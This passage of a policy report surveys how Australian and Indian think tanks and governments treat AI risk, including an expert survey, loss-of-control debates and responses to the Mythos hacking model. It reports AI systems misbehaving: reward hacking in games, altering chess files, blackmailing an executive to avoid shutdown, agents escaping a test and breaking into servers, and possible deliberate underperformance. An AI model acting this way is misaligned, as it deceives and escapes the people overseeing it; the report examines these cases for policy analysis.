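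The survey came out during a political dispute over AI regulation. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had called for a pause on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI until officials worked out which risks existing regulators could already handle. The governing Labor Party was split. According to the Australians for AI Safety press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the industry minister, Tim Ayres, favoured a lighter touch, while his predecessor, Ed Husic, wanted a comprehensive framework. Sadler presented the survey as the missing analysis of what existing regulators could handle. He conceded that they were best placed to deal with AI in medical devices and aircraft, but said nobody was in charge of general-purpose models.

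The charity borrowed its approach from Britain's national risk assessment, which scores dangers by likelihood and impact so that ministers can compare a flood with a terrorist attack. The experts considered five threats:

- **Unreliable agent actions**, in which an AI agent pursues the right goal badly, for example by reporting security tests that it never ran.
- **Unauthorised agent actions**, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that its user did not set.
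- **Open-weight misuse**, in which people remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download.
- **Access to dangerous capabilities**, in which a model helps people carry out cyberattacks or build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Loss of control**, in which a laboratory can no longer control a model because it copies itself, improves itself or gets out of containment.

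For each threat, the experts judged whether the government's current measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be. Moderate harm began at about nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in costs. The higher levels were "significant" (41 to 200 deaths, or A$200 million to A$2 billion), "severe" (201 to 1,000 deaths, or A$2 billion to A$20 billion) and "catastrophic" (more than 1,000 deaths, or more than A$20 billion).

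The charity set out the results threat by threat in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cyber security.

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | At least 55% likely to cause moderate harm | At least significant harm if it occurs | Catastrophic harm if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
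| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

*Share of experts giving each answer.*

Access to dangerous capabilities was the panel's top priority. The experts put its chance of causing at least moderate harm at 40% to 50% within five years, and expected the harm to be severe, meaning 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion a year. They thought loss of control much less likely, at 10% to 20%, but it was the only threat whose median severity rating was catastrophic.

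### Weighing the survey

The 10% to 20% figure is the chance of passing the lowest threshold, not the chance of a catastrophe. One bad attack on a large company could cost A$20 million. The experts judged severity in a separate question.

Sadler and Freeman claim that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence, but they pair the chance of a modest harm with the severity of a possible large one. UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic a 5% to 25% likelihood and a catastrophic impact. British officials reach such ratings by describing one "reasonable worst-case scenario" and then estimating the chance of that whole scenario, as UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains. The two sets of figures would be comparable only if every loss of control that cost A$20 million went on to kill more than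 1,000 people or cost more than A$20 billion. The top impact band also has no upper limit, so it would include both an accident that killed 1,100 people and a pandemic that killed hundreds of thousands.

The claim that all five AI threats exceed traditional dangers, such as a terrorist attack on public transport, has a similar problem. British officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, while the Australian panel used five years for all risks. If a danger stays constant, a 15% chance over two years becomes about 33% over five, so some of the gap between AI and terrorism may come from the longer period.

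Labels for probabilities can also cause confusion. Sadler and Freeman call 10% to 20% "far from a remote chance", but in the British register anything from 5% to 25% counts as "highly unlikely", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Both descriptions are fair, because a one-in-seven chance of something terrible is unlikely but still worth planning for.

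The panel may lean towards people who already worry about AI, since they are probably more willing to help an AI safety charity with a survey. The press release describes its members as experts from "top universities, law firms and AI labs", and the contributors it names include the head of AI safety at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and a governance researcher at MIT FutureTech. The members also disagreed. At least half put the chance of loss of control at 20% or lower, while 18% thought it more likely than not. No one has a record of past cases to check either group's estimates against.

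*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a larger study published by MIT FutureTech, offers some support. It surveyed 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. Their examples of catastrophe, more than a million deaths or US$100 billion in losses, were far worse than Good Ancestors' threshold. Like the Australian panel, they ranked dangerous capabilities among the worst threats. They also included competition between developers and states, which many defence writers treat as a reason to move faster. The two studies are not wholly independent, since one of the Australian contributors works for MIT FutureTech.

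The panel's view of current measures is stronger evidence than its forecasts, because experts on law and policy can judge what powers Australian regulators have. When 93% found the measures against loss of control inadequate, Australia had no public body that tested advanced models.

Sadler and Freeman proposed that Australia urge Washington and Beijing to be cautious, as it had during the nuclear arms race, and set up an institute to run "sovereign evaluations" of models. They also proposed that it extend its critical infrastructure law to all AI infrastructure and regulate developers directly. "Sovereign" here meant being able to test other countries' models, a more modest ambition than building one's own.

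The survey soon appeared in other security writing. A later article in The Strategist repeated that the consequences of losing control could rival a pandemic's, but left out the estimate of how likely this was. An article for the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, cited a survey in which the vast majority of experts found current measures inadequate, and credited Good Ancestors with mapping the gaps. Australia has no national risk assessment of its own, so writers who wanted a number had few alternatives.

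### Extinction on the Sydney Dialogue stage

On 4 December 2025, at the Sydney Dialogue, ASPI's conference on technology and security, convenor David Wroe hosted a discussion of "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will destroy humanity. In the weeks before, ASPI had interviewed Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, about rogue AI and misuse. The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025) reports the conference discussion.

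Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher known for his warnings on the subject, put the probability close to 100%. He said developers would need the equivalent of a perpetual safety device that worked for every model any company ever made, in every environment and despite any malicious training data. Asked for an example, he imagined an AI agent cooling the planet to make its servers run better. He wanted governments to ban such systems until someone could guarantee their safety.

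Daisy McGregor, who leads British policy at Anthropic, thought the probability was above zero but lower than she had believed in 2023. She had worked for the British government around the time of the Bletchley summit, when models were improving in large jumps and officials had no expertise. Since then governments had learned to test models before release. She thought researchers could solve the safety problems while companies developed the models.

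They agreed that AI as capable as people could come mainly from more computing power, without a major breakthrough. They disagreed about whether people would get a second chance after a failure. Aircraft became safe through steady improvement because engineers learned from crashes, but that approach will not work if one failure by a superintelligent system would be irreversible. The optimism of McGregor, whose employer sells the models in question, depends on finding failures early, while they are small. But she based it mostly on governments being better informed, which is different from knowing how to control something cleverer than its makers.

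Neither speaker belonged to ASPI, and Wroe chaired the session without arguing a side. On the same day, The Strategist published *AI is already leading. The question is whether we are* (2025), which raised the more conventional worry that AI was beginning to shape the decisions of national-security officials and that government might adapt too slowly.

### The government builds a testing body

Ministers had announced an Australian AI Safety Institute a little over a week earlier, in late November. In the announcement (Australian Government, 2025), Ayres spoke of keeping Australians safe from "any malign uses of AI", which frames the risk as misuse. The National AI Plan, released on 2 December, relied on existing laws and regulators and dropped the mandatory guardrails that Husic had wanted. A critic writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) complained that the plan committed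 Australia to nothing beyond what current law allowed.

By the middle of 2026 the government's language had changed. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, spoke at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney on 7 July (MLex, *AI safety not the brake on opportunity but the enabler*, 2026). He said in *AI Safety Forum* that the defining question of AI safety is whether humans remain in control of what AI does. He separated everyday harms, such as unsafe chatbots for children, from frontier risks, which included help with biological weapons, mass persuasion "and above all, misalignment".

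He illustrated misalignment with three experiments. In 2016 an OpenAI system playing a boat-racing game for points learned to circle a lagoon collecting them and never finished the race. In 2025 a leading model losing to a strong chess program altered the files that stored the positions of the pieces. In another test that year, a model managing a fictional company's email discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. Charlton stressed that the last case was a deliberately engineered simulation.

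The new institute's tasks are to test models, advise regulators and help shape international rules. It began testing frontier models in its first month, and in May it signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts to share methods and intelligence on risks. It is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study what can go wrong when AI agents from many companies interact. It also supports a project by CSIRO, the national science agency, on how people can check the work of highly capable systems.

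Charlton compared AI with aircraft, which may not fly without a certificate of airworthiness, and said unaligned systems should not enter critical infrastructure. The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot enforce that standard. Its budget is also small. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, puts it at A$29.4 million over four years, or a little over A$7 million a year. Singapore spends about A$11 million a year on its equivalent, and Canada about A$10 million. Britain allocated around A$460 million to its institute in the 2025 spending review.

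Charlton also made a competitiveness argument in the speech, saying that no country would win the AI race with technology its own citizens distrusted, so safety would help Australia capture the benefits. McDonald and colleagues made the same case for Britain and Canada in February. Both arguments have a gap, because customers can reject an unsafe chatbot but have no say over a model that escapes during testing.

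By 10 July, Charlton had signalled that the government might introduce new regulatory powers, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a summary on an independent MP's website. On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a speech, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026). ARM Hub's *Prime Minister Albanese* reports that he announced an Office of AI in his department and mandatory Australian standards that he would bring to Parliament early in 2027.

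Charlton had told the forum that researchers were catching these behaviours while the models were still in the laboratory. Nine days after he spoke, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

### ASPI's leaders on the break-in

Open Forum's *Running amok* reprints the article that Wroe and Justin Bassi, ASPI's executive director, wrote for The Strategist in late July. Bassi worked on national security and foreign policy in government before joining ASPI. Wroe and Bassi compare OpenAI's agents to a student who slips out of an exam, breaks into the teacher's office and steals the answers.

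Wroe and Bassi point out that most recent debate had been about malicious people using powerful models, whereas in this case the AI had acted without anyone telling it to. They call this misalignment and blame the way companies build AI. Models are becoming more capable, and developers are training them as agents that pursue broad goals over many steps with little supervision. The more steps a model takes alone, the more chances it has to do something nobody wanted. Wroe and Bassi regret that politicians had tended to dismiss misalignment as science fiction, and they praise Charlton for raising it before the break-in.

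They also acknowledge that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its test. They argue that the experiment is still a reasonable guide to future trouble because safeguards become harder to design as models become more capable.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, described the same event differently. On 24 July it introduced the event as a test by OpenAI that had "demonstrated advanced AI-enabled cyber exploitation techniques", and spoke of both opportunities and risks (Australian Signals Directorate 2026). The agency first emphasised what the models could do, while Wroe and Bassi were more concerned that nobody had asked the models to do it.

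Their remedy is less clear than their diagnosis. They say it is irresponsible to release frontier models without sufficient safeguards, and they criticise Beijing for encouraging its laboratories to publish models that anyone can download and change. They finish by asking "responsible nations" to devise a global regime that would separate powerful AI from dangerous AI. But a rule about release would not have stopped agents that escaped during a test. Rules for how companies contain and monitor models during testing might have, but the article does not propose any. Downloadable models are mainly a problem of misuse, and Wroe and Bassi had set out to distinguish the break-in from misuse.

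Even so, the article shows how much ASPI had changed. A year earlier the warning had come from a charity, and now the institute's two most relevant officials were giving it in the magazine. On 31 July ASPI launched an AI and Security Program under Wroe. Cyber Daily's *ASPI launches AI and Security Program to tackle national security challenges* (2026) lists the program's subjects as cyber threats, critical infrastructure, defence adoption and global governance.

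Australia may itself have since been hacked by an AI model. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert cites news in late September that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers as an example of why the United States and China need guardrails.

### China, AUKUS and the wish to win

Elsewhere ASPI's staff write about AI mainly as a contest between states, and the danger they describe is falling behind. The institute's best-known product, the Critical Technology Tracker, ranks countries by their share of the most-cited research. In 2024 it put China first in 57 of 64 technologies. The tracker covers many of the fields, including AI and autonomous systems, that Australia, Britain and the United States are developing together under the second part of AUKUS, their 2021 defence pact.

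ASPI's China researchers have also proposed a different meaning for "AI safety". In The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, they summarise a report that ASPI produced with the Human Rights Foundation in late 2025. They found that AI now does much of China's online censorship, that the state funds language models to monitor speech in Uyghur and Tibetan, and that courts, police and prisons use AI at every stage of a criminal case. They argue that Silicon Valley's idea of safety overlooks abuse by governments. They want democracies to bar opaque or politically filtered models from public procurement, restrict exports of surveillance technology and require companies to disclose hidden censorship.

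The harm they describe is real, but it comes from AI that does exactly what its owner wants. Solving misalignment would not fix this problem, since a perfectly aligned censorship system would be more oppressive than an unreliable one.

Wroe himself holds both positions. In an article recommending closer cooperation with Japan on AI, he wrote that Australia would still want American frontier models and would want its American ally "to outcompete China". This is consistent with his July article if a secure American lead would give American companies time to be careful. The opposite is at least as plausible, since OpenAI was already among the leaders when its agents escaped, and Wroe and Bassi name rivalry with China among the pressures against caution.

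The AI masterclass that ASPI (2026) held on 14 September showed this mixture. The speakers included Charlton, Ayres, the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, and representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the six panels covered misalignment, loss of control and cyber attacks. The others dealt with Australia's place among the AI powers, a sovereign AI industry, adoption in the Indo-Pacific, China, and defence. In describing the defence panel, the organisers said that armed forces were using AI to shorten decision times and speed up targeting, and asked what opportunities this offered Australia and where its rivals stood. The Lowy Institute's author had warned that shorter decision times in nuclear early-warning systems make miscalculation more likely.

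Wroe and Bassi do not say whether China would be one of the responsible nations in their regime. If it is, Canberra would have to negotiate over safety with a government that, according to ASPI's own researchers, defines safety as the security of the regime. If it is not, the agreement would leave out one of the two countries that build the most capable models.

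## India: MP-IDSA, NatStrat and the risks beside "AI for all"

In the weeks before and during the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026, several authors close to India's security establishment warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. The government presented the summit mainly as a way to spread AI's benefits. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April gave both the government and these authors a more immediate worry, because an American company was deciding who could use a model that finds flaws in the software Indian banks and ministries run on.

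### Two institutes and their ties to the state

Of the institutes discussed so far, the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA) has the closest ties to its defence ministry. MP-IDSA says that the ministry funds it and that it functions autonomously. Its *RTI Information* (2026), a disclosure under India's freedom-of-information law, traces the institute to an initiative by Yeshwantrao Chavan, who was defence minister when it opened in 1965. An earlier edition lists the Foreign Secretary and the Defence Secretary among the ex officio members of its governing council. The institute trains civilian and military officers every year.

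Neither of the institute's 2026 briefs on advanced AI proposes a bigger military budget. Such a proposal would be expected here if defence ministry funding pushed authors towards dangers that defence spending can address. Both briefs carry a disclaimer that the views are the author's and not necessarily those of the institute or the government.

NatStrat is tied to the state through its people. Its *Who We Are* describes an independent, not-for-profit centre that tries to bridge research and policy making. Its convenor, Pankaj Saran, was deputy national security adviser to Prime Minister Narendra Modi from 2018 to 2021. According to his official NatStrat biography, *Pankaj Saran*, he is also a member of the National Security Advisory Board, a group of outside experts who advise the government. His articles are not official policy, but he can make the same arguments privately to the people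 who set it.

### "AI for All"

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published India's first AI strategy in 2018 under the slogan "AI for All". In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees, or US$1.2 billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a paper arguing that India should add a "Competitiveness in AI" strategy to "AI for All", because the slogan describes who should benefit from AI but not how India would keep up with its rivals.

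The government used the summit to present the same vision to a larger audience. Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted delegations from more than 80 countries and about 300,000 participants. When Modi opened the summit on 19 February, he set out a vision called M.A.N.A.V., which spells the Hindi word for "human". The letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate systems. "Sovereignty" meant that data belongs to its rightful owner, and "accessible" meant that AI must not be a monopoly. Accountable governance includes "robust oversight", which could cover a system that resists being switched off, but none of the five points mentions one.

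Hardeep Puri, a politician from the ruling party, gave Indian readers a more nationalist version a week later. In *From Panini to the AI stack*, Puri (2026) linked the summit to the ancient grammarian Panini and the university at Nalanda. He presented the danger as exclusion, and warned against letting "only a few capitals" decide how AI systems are built.

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a large foreign-policy institute in New Delhi, shares much of this outlook. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) draws seven recommendations from 22 events that ORF had held since August 2025, from Nagpur to California. India's foreign ministry or one of its missions abroad partnered in four of the events. The recommendations cover trust, data protection, skills, large-scale deployment, digital public infrastructure, energy, and coalitions of middle powers.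 None deals with loss of control or catastrophe. Speakers in Geneva came closest to these subjects when they considered "abandoned" AI agents that keep running on connected systems and spread weaknesses between them.

Yadav and colleagues want India to become the world's "use-case capital", where developers prove that AI works in poor, crowded and multilingual settings. They write that India need not win the race to build frontier models. McDonald and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Britain and Canada, but they prioritise adoption in industry and the armed forces, while ORF prioritises development in the Global South. Both plans leave the behaviour of the underlying models to the companies that build them.

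Some Indian security specialists want India to be the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In November 2024 a retired air force officer told the Vivekananda International Foundation, another New Delhi institute, that the first country to build AGI would make nuclear weapons and warships obsolete and leave other countries "digitally enslaved", according to the institute's report. He mentioned that such a system could copy itself, but his solution was for India to build one first.

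### *India's AI Gambit*

On 15 January 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, released a report that tried to bring catastrophic risk into this debate. The group has worked on water disputes, terrorism and nuclear disarmament, and it is not a defence institute. But Alok Joshi, chairman of the National Security Advisory Board, launched the report, Saran wrote its foreword, and NatStrat co-hosted the event. Senior figures from the armed forces and the office of the government's principal scientific adviser attended. *India's AI Gambit* (2026), the group's account of the day, describes the launch as probably the first gathering of senior Indian policymakers to discuss the risks of AI systems that escalate on their own.

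*India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026) argues that Indian policymakers fear losing national sovereignty, while the countries racing to build advanced AI risk losing human sovereignty. It says India should worry about both and extend "AI for All" to "AI for Sovereignty, Science and Security", with more computing power, more basic research and protection against extreme risks. It credits the IndiaAI Mission with 38,000 specialised chips, which developers can rent at about a quarter of the international price, but puts the American total at 850,000.

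They propose a class of "totally unacceptable" systems, which contains four kinds:

- systems that can manipulate cyber security on a large scale;
- systems that can help users make chemical or biological weapons;
- systems capable of deception, self-replication and behaviour outside human control;
- systems that can manipulate people on a large scale.

Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, gave a slightly different list at the launch. He kept biological and chemical weapons, listed self-replication and loss of control separately, added models that could disrupt nuclear weapons, and left out cyber attacks and mass manipulation. Officials would have to settle such differences before turning the list into a rule, because each item would affect which products a company may sell in India.

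Waslekar asked the National Security Council to meet urgently to find ways to stop or regulate imports of the dangerous models, require a "national security assessment card" for every model that a company builds in India or imports, and set up a unit to follow new threats hour by hour. The printed report calls the cards "national security impact reports". He also wanted Parliament to debate AI policy, which he said bureaucrats had managed among themselves for too long.

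The paper explains these dangers in terms an Indian security official would recognise. Terrorists have had to smuggle men and weapons into the country, but a group with a capable model might design a pathogen without crossing a border. India's dense cities and weak rural health services would help it spread. The paper treats runaway AI more briefly. It says nothing could be done once it happened, so the only option is to prevent it, and it quotes a business leader who said India should prepare even if there were only a 10% chance of AGI by 2030. In the British debate, Lord Markham put the risk of disaster at 10% but concluded that his country should not stop alone.

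Import controls would be hard to enforce because Indian companies use most foreign models over the internet, through cloud services, so nothing passes through customs. The government could order cloud providers to block a model, but it could not easily stop people from downloading one that its developer had published. Even under a perfect ban, a pathogen designed abroad with a forbidden model could still reach Delhi, which is the same weakness British ministers saw in a "kill switch".

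The list would also have excluded Mythos, whose hacking ability fits the description of a system that can manipulate cyber security on a large scale. Yet from the spring onwards the Indian government was trying to obtain the model to repair its own systems. Waslekar and colleagues wrote before the announcement and could not have foreseen this, but any rule that bans a model for what it can do will sometimes keep it from defenders. Licensing a few public bodies to use such a model in sealed conditions would avoid this, though the word "unacceptable" leaves little room for licences.

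The paper argues that India's size should give it influence over foreign companies, because it supplies them with customers, engineers and data. India can therefore demand safer products, the paper says, if it has the courage. The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models suggests that influence also runs the other way. The paper notes that most Indian start-ups adapt foreign models, and warns that a foreign government or company could withhold critical AI in a crisis.

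### Indian sceptics and the government's guidelines

Waslekar and colleagues also report the opposing view. Researchers interviewed at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, a leading engineering university, favoured innovation first and caution later. Srinivasa Chakravarthy, a neuroscientist there, said that nuclear energy had threatened human existence since its discovery, "but we are still there, too". Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, who researches the ethics of AI, said that existential risk would never be central to Indian debate, because the country's problems were biased data, surveillance, opaque government and fragile supply chains.

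Narayanan's argument is the stronger of the two. A country with limited money and few specialists has to set priorities, and a biased system that denies somebody a loan does harm today. Survival of nuclear crises so far is weaker evidence, because only survivors can look back on a crisis, and their record will always look reassuring. Chakravarthy concludes that safety depends on the culture of the people who use a technology, which also assumes that people remain its users.

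The government is less sceptical than these researchers. In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued guidelines that, according to Waslekar and colleagues, list loss of control and national security among the main categories of AI risk, alongside malicious use, bias, poor transparency and systemic risk. They praise officials for being more forward-looking than the scholars. But they found that India's AI Safety Institute, set up in early 2025, concentrates on problems such as bias, misinformation and watermarking. It works through partner universities and laboratories and has no enforcement powers. If the government introduced assessment cards, the institute would be the obvious body to do the testing, but it would need different staff and legal powers.

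### Saran's request for a sober assessment

Two weeks after the launch, Saran made a milder version of the report's case in *India's AI Moment* (2026). He wrote that AI raises concerns beyond misuse by individuals or groups, including control, accountability and unintended escalation, and that these called for "careful, sober assessment rather than alarmist responses". He suggested that the National Security Council Secretariat, the council's permanent staff, study the case for security assessments of advanced AI and run exercises on possible crises. These would range from biological threats to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help.

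Saran had spoken more dramatically at the launch, saying that today's choices about AI "will determine our existence as human race". His foreword also cited the international call to ban superintelligence, which by then had more than 120,000 signatures, without endorsing it. The article does not mention the call. The difference may only reflect the audience, since officials are more likely to accept a study than a prohibition.

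A sober approach also has a practical advantage. A crisis exercise costs little, commits the government to nothing, and shows officials which decisions they could not make in time. Saran's other request, for safeguards in public procurement, is easier to carry out than Waslekar's import controls because a ministry can refuse to buy an untested model without a new law, though this would not affect private buyers. Both men think the National Security Council should handle this work, so they treat loss of control as a matter for the security services as well as the technology ministry.

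### Chadha and the weapon that could not be recalled

Vivek Chadha, a retired colonel and senior fellow at MP-IDSA, published the institute's most direct warning on 20 February, the day after Modi opened the summit. In *Dealing With the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra*, Chadha (2026) compares AGI to the most powerful weapon in the Indian epics. In the *Mahabharata*, which tells of a war between two branches of a royal family, the teacher Drona passes the secret of the Brahmastra to his son Ashwatthama. Near the end of the war, Ashwatthama fires it in anger and the hero Arjuna responds with his own. Arjuna recalls his weapon when he sees what the two will do, but Ashwatthama does not know how to recall his. It strikes a child in the womb, and only divine intervention undoes the harm.

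Chadha expects AGI to teach itself and warns that people may lose control of the direction of its learning. It could then preserve and copy itself, and deceive its makers, in pursuit of what it saw as its own interest or the planet's. He accepts that such a system might build a better world than selfish humans have, but thinks even a slight possibility of humans becoming "the 'other'" could mean catastrophe. He cites the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction and, unlike many who quote it, explains which danger he has in mind.

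He wrote this five months before ASPI's leaders made a similar argument, and without being prompted by an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. He is a senior member of staff at an institute that the defence ministry funds, so his brief is good evidence that a defence institute can take loss of control seriously without such an incident, though it does not show that his colleagues agree.

The epic is a better analogy for the race to build AGI than for AGI itself. Chadha blames the war on greed for power, a belief that victory was worth any gamble, and respected elders who hesitated when they could have stopped it. Rules of combat that both sides had accepted broke down once winning mattered more. He concludes that a winner-takes-all approach to AGI would produce a battlefield without victors, whereas Markham had used the prospect of a single winner as a reason to continue.

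The comparison is less exact on control. The Brahmastra can be recalled, and Ashwatthama fails to recall it because he lacks the character and training. Chadha therefore asks how to keep the weapon from an Ashwatthama, a question about misuse that assumes some Arjuna could be trusted with it. But if the problem is that nobody knows how to correct a system more capable than its makers, giving it to wise and disciplined people does not help. In Britain, Browne argued that nobody should build such a system. Chadha cannot easily say the same, because he believes AGI is inevitable and that experts disagree only about the date. Waslekar and colleagues, however, report that many Indian experts doubt it will arrive at all.

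### Would a financial task force work for AI?

Chadha proposes an international organisation modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), with India taking the lead. The G7 countries set up the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist finance. It was not created by a treaty and cannot impose fines. Its members agree on standards that require governments, for example, to make money laundering a crime and have banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Officials from other countries then visit each state and grade both its laws and how well they work. Regional bodies apply the same standards to non-members, so most of the world takes part. The separate Egmont Group helps national financial intelligence units exchange information.

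The FATF exerts pressure through publicity. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan, and it can put those that refuse to cooperate on a "black list" and call on other states to take measures against them. Foreign banks then check customers from listed countries more closely, and some stop dealing with them. The method is familiar to Indian defence readers because Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and changed its laws to get off it. Chadha wrote a book on terrorist finance before he turned to AGI.

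Parts of this would suit AI. A group of willing governments could agree on standards and inspect one another without waiting for a treaty. This would be most useful against misuse, where lax rules in any one country can put others at risk. Reviewers could check, for example, whether a state requires its laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA, or its data centres to know who is renting large amounts of computing power. These duties resemble a bank's duty to know its customers.

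The FATF model has a gap at each step when applied to loss of control. Bankers know what a suspicious payment looks like, but scientists have no agreed test for whether people can control a system more capable than they are. Country reviews take many months and come years apart, while AI companies release new models several times a year. The FATF system is worth having because it makes money laundering harder, but criminals still launder a great deal. If one uncontrolled AI system could do irreversible harm, a regime that catches most cases would not be enough.

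The most serious difficulty is India's lack of leverage. The FATF's founders included the countries with the largest financial centres, and they could put pressure on states that needed access to their banks. Companies in the United States and China build the strongest AI models. Except perhaps for access to its market, India has nothing to withhold that either country needs as badly as Pakistan needed foreign finance. An AI task force that relied on market access would need a penalty like Waslekar's import controls, preferably applied jointly with several other large buyers. Chadha does not propose a list or a penalty. He grants that AI is too decentralised for a single body to regulate, and describes a platform for joint initiatives and for collecting experts' warnings. Without inspections that have consequences, this platform would be closer to the UN's new scientific panel than to the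 FATF.

Chadha bases his case for Indian leadership on India's population, its standing in the Global South, its technical talent and its position outside great-power rivalry. Developing countries may well trust New Delhi more than Washington or Beijing. But India has a disputed border with China and close technology ties with the United States, so Beijing may not see it as neutral. India's reluctance to support UN resolutions on autonomous weapons also weakens its claim to speak for restraint. Chadha reads "accountable governance" and "sovereignty" in Modi's M.A.N.A.V. vision as a basis for guardrails on AGI, which is more than the prime minister promised.

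Participants at an ORF meeting in Johannesburg proposed an idea from the same field, an AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which large economies use to monitor risks to the financial system. The forum would have the same trouble with leverage, but transparency requires less of powerful states than control does.

### Pradhan on who gets Mythos

Three months later MP-IDSA published *The Making of a Mythos* (Pradhan, 2026), a brief dated 20 May that raises a different complaint. Meghna Pradhan, a research analyst at the institute, objects that a private company was deciding which other private companies could use a model with consequences for the whole world's financial and computer systems. No statute, treaty or accountability mechanism governed the decision, and most of the chosen partners were American firms that already had strong defences. She accepts that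 releasing the model publicly would have armed criminals.

She describes how Mythos shortens the time defenders have to repair software. Finding a flaw and building a tool to exploit it used to be separate jobs with an interval between them, but Mythos does both at nearly the same speed. It is also cheap. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost less than US$50, as part of a series of 1,000 runs that cost US$20,000. Restricting access did not fully work, because a small group of outsiders got into Mythos through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced its programme.

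Pradhan's argument about inequality is partly at odds with her evidence that Mythos's lead is small. She reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found comparable hacking ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 used AI to find about 1,000 flaws, and that two independent laboratories reproduced much of what Mythos found with cheaper public models. If so, India loses less than it seems to from Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos. Pradhan answers that public models can find flaws, but that Mythos is distinctive in checking and exploiting them without help. Attackers need that ability more than defenders do, since a defender who knows about a flaw can repair it without building an exploit.

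The brief discusses loss of control, but this risk shapes little of its advice. Pradhan notes that Mythos showed signs of knowing it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts and may have underperformed on purpose. She warns that models which manage what their testers see could weaken human oversight, and that any sufficiently capable system may develop abilities its designers never intended. She therefore recommends that countries in India's position press for transparent rules on testing and learn to check companies' claims themselves. The rest of the brief is about dependence and cyber security.

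She considers four routes for India:

| Route | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Buy Mythos-class systems | Quickest to deploy | Expensive, and the seller or its government can withdraw access |
| Work through Indian IT firms that partner with companies in Anthropic's programme | Some control and shared expertise | Foreign partners keep the valuable parts |
| Replace foreign software with Indian software | Sovereign control | Slow |
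| Run Indian or open models for security work | Tools suited to Indian needs | Weaker than the best models for now |

Pradhan leans towards running Indian or open models. She cites MayaOS as an example of how slowly Indian software spreads. The defence ministry began developing the operating system in 2021 to replace Windows, but few of its systems use it yet.

She thinks better tools would solve only half the problem. Indian banks have built layers of special software on top of old central systems, so each flaw takes longer to fix. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack two months earlier, but the affected Indian machines had not installed the update. Thousands of urgent findings from Mythos might overwhelm such institutions. This is the most useful point in the brief for a government, because it holds whether or not Anthropic shares the model.

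### What the government did about Mythos

The government treated Mythos first as a threat to banks. On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the heads of banks and cyber security bodies, called the danger unprecedented and told the banks to secure their systems. Ministers also set up a panel under C.S. Setty, chairman of the State Bank of India, to assess the risks, as Pradhan reports. The central bank sent advisories to the firms it regulates, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*.

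The government also wanted access to Mythos. A few unnamed Indian organisations received it through Anthropic's programme, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Aryan (2026), in *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats*, reported in July that Indian agencies had briefly used Anthropic's latest models before American restrictions ended foreign access. Ten days later S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, said that access to Mythos was a priority and that talks with Washington and the company were under way. Meanwhile the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), which handles cyber attacks, was testing software with substitute models that offered 60% to 70% of Mythos's capability, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Pradhan had favoured a similar route, but officials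 described the substitutes as a stopgap.

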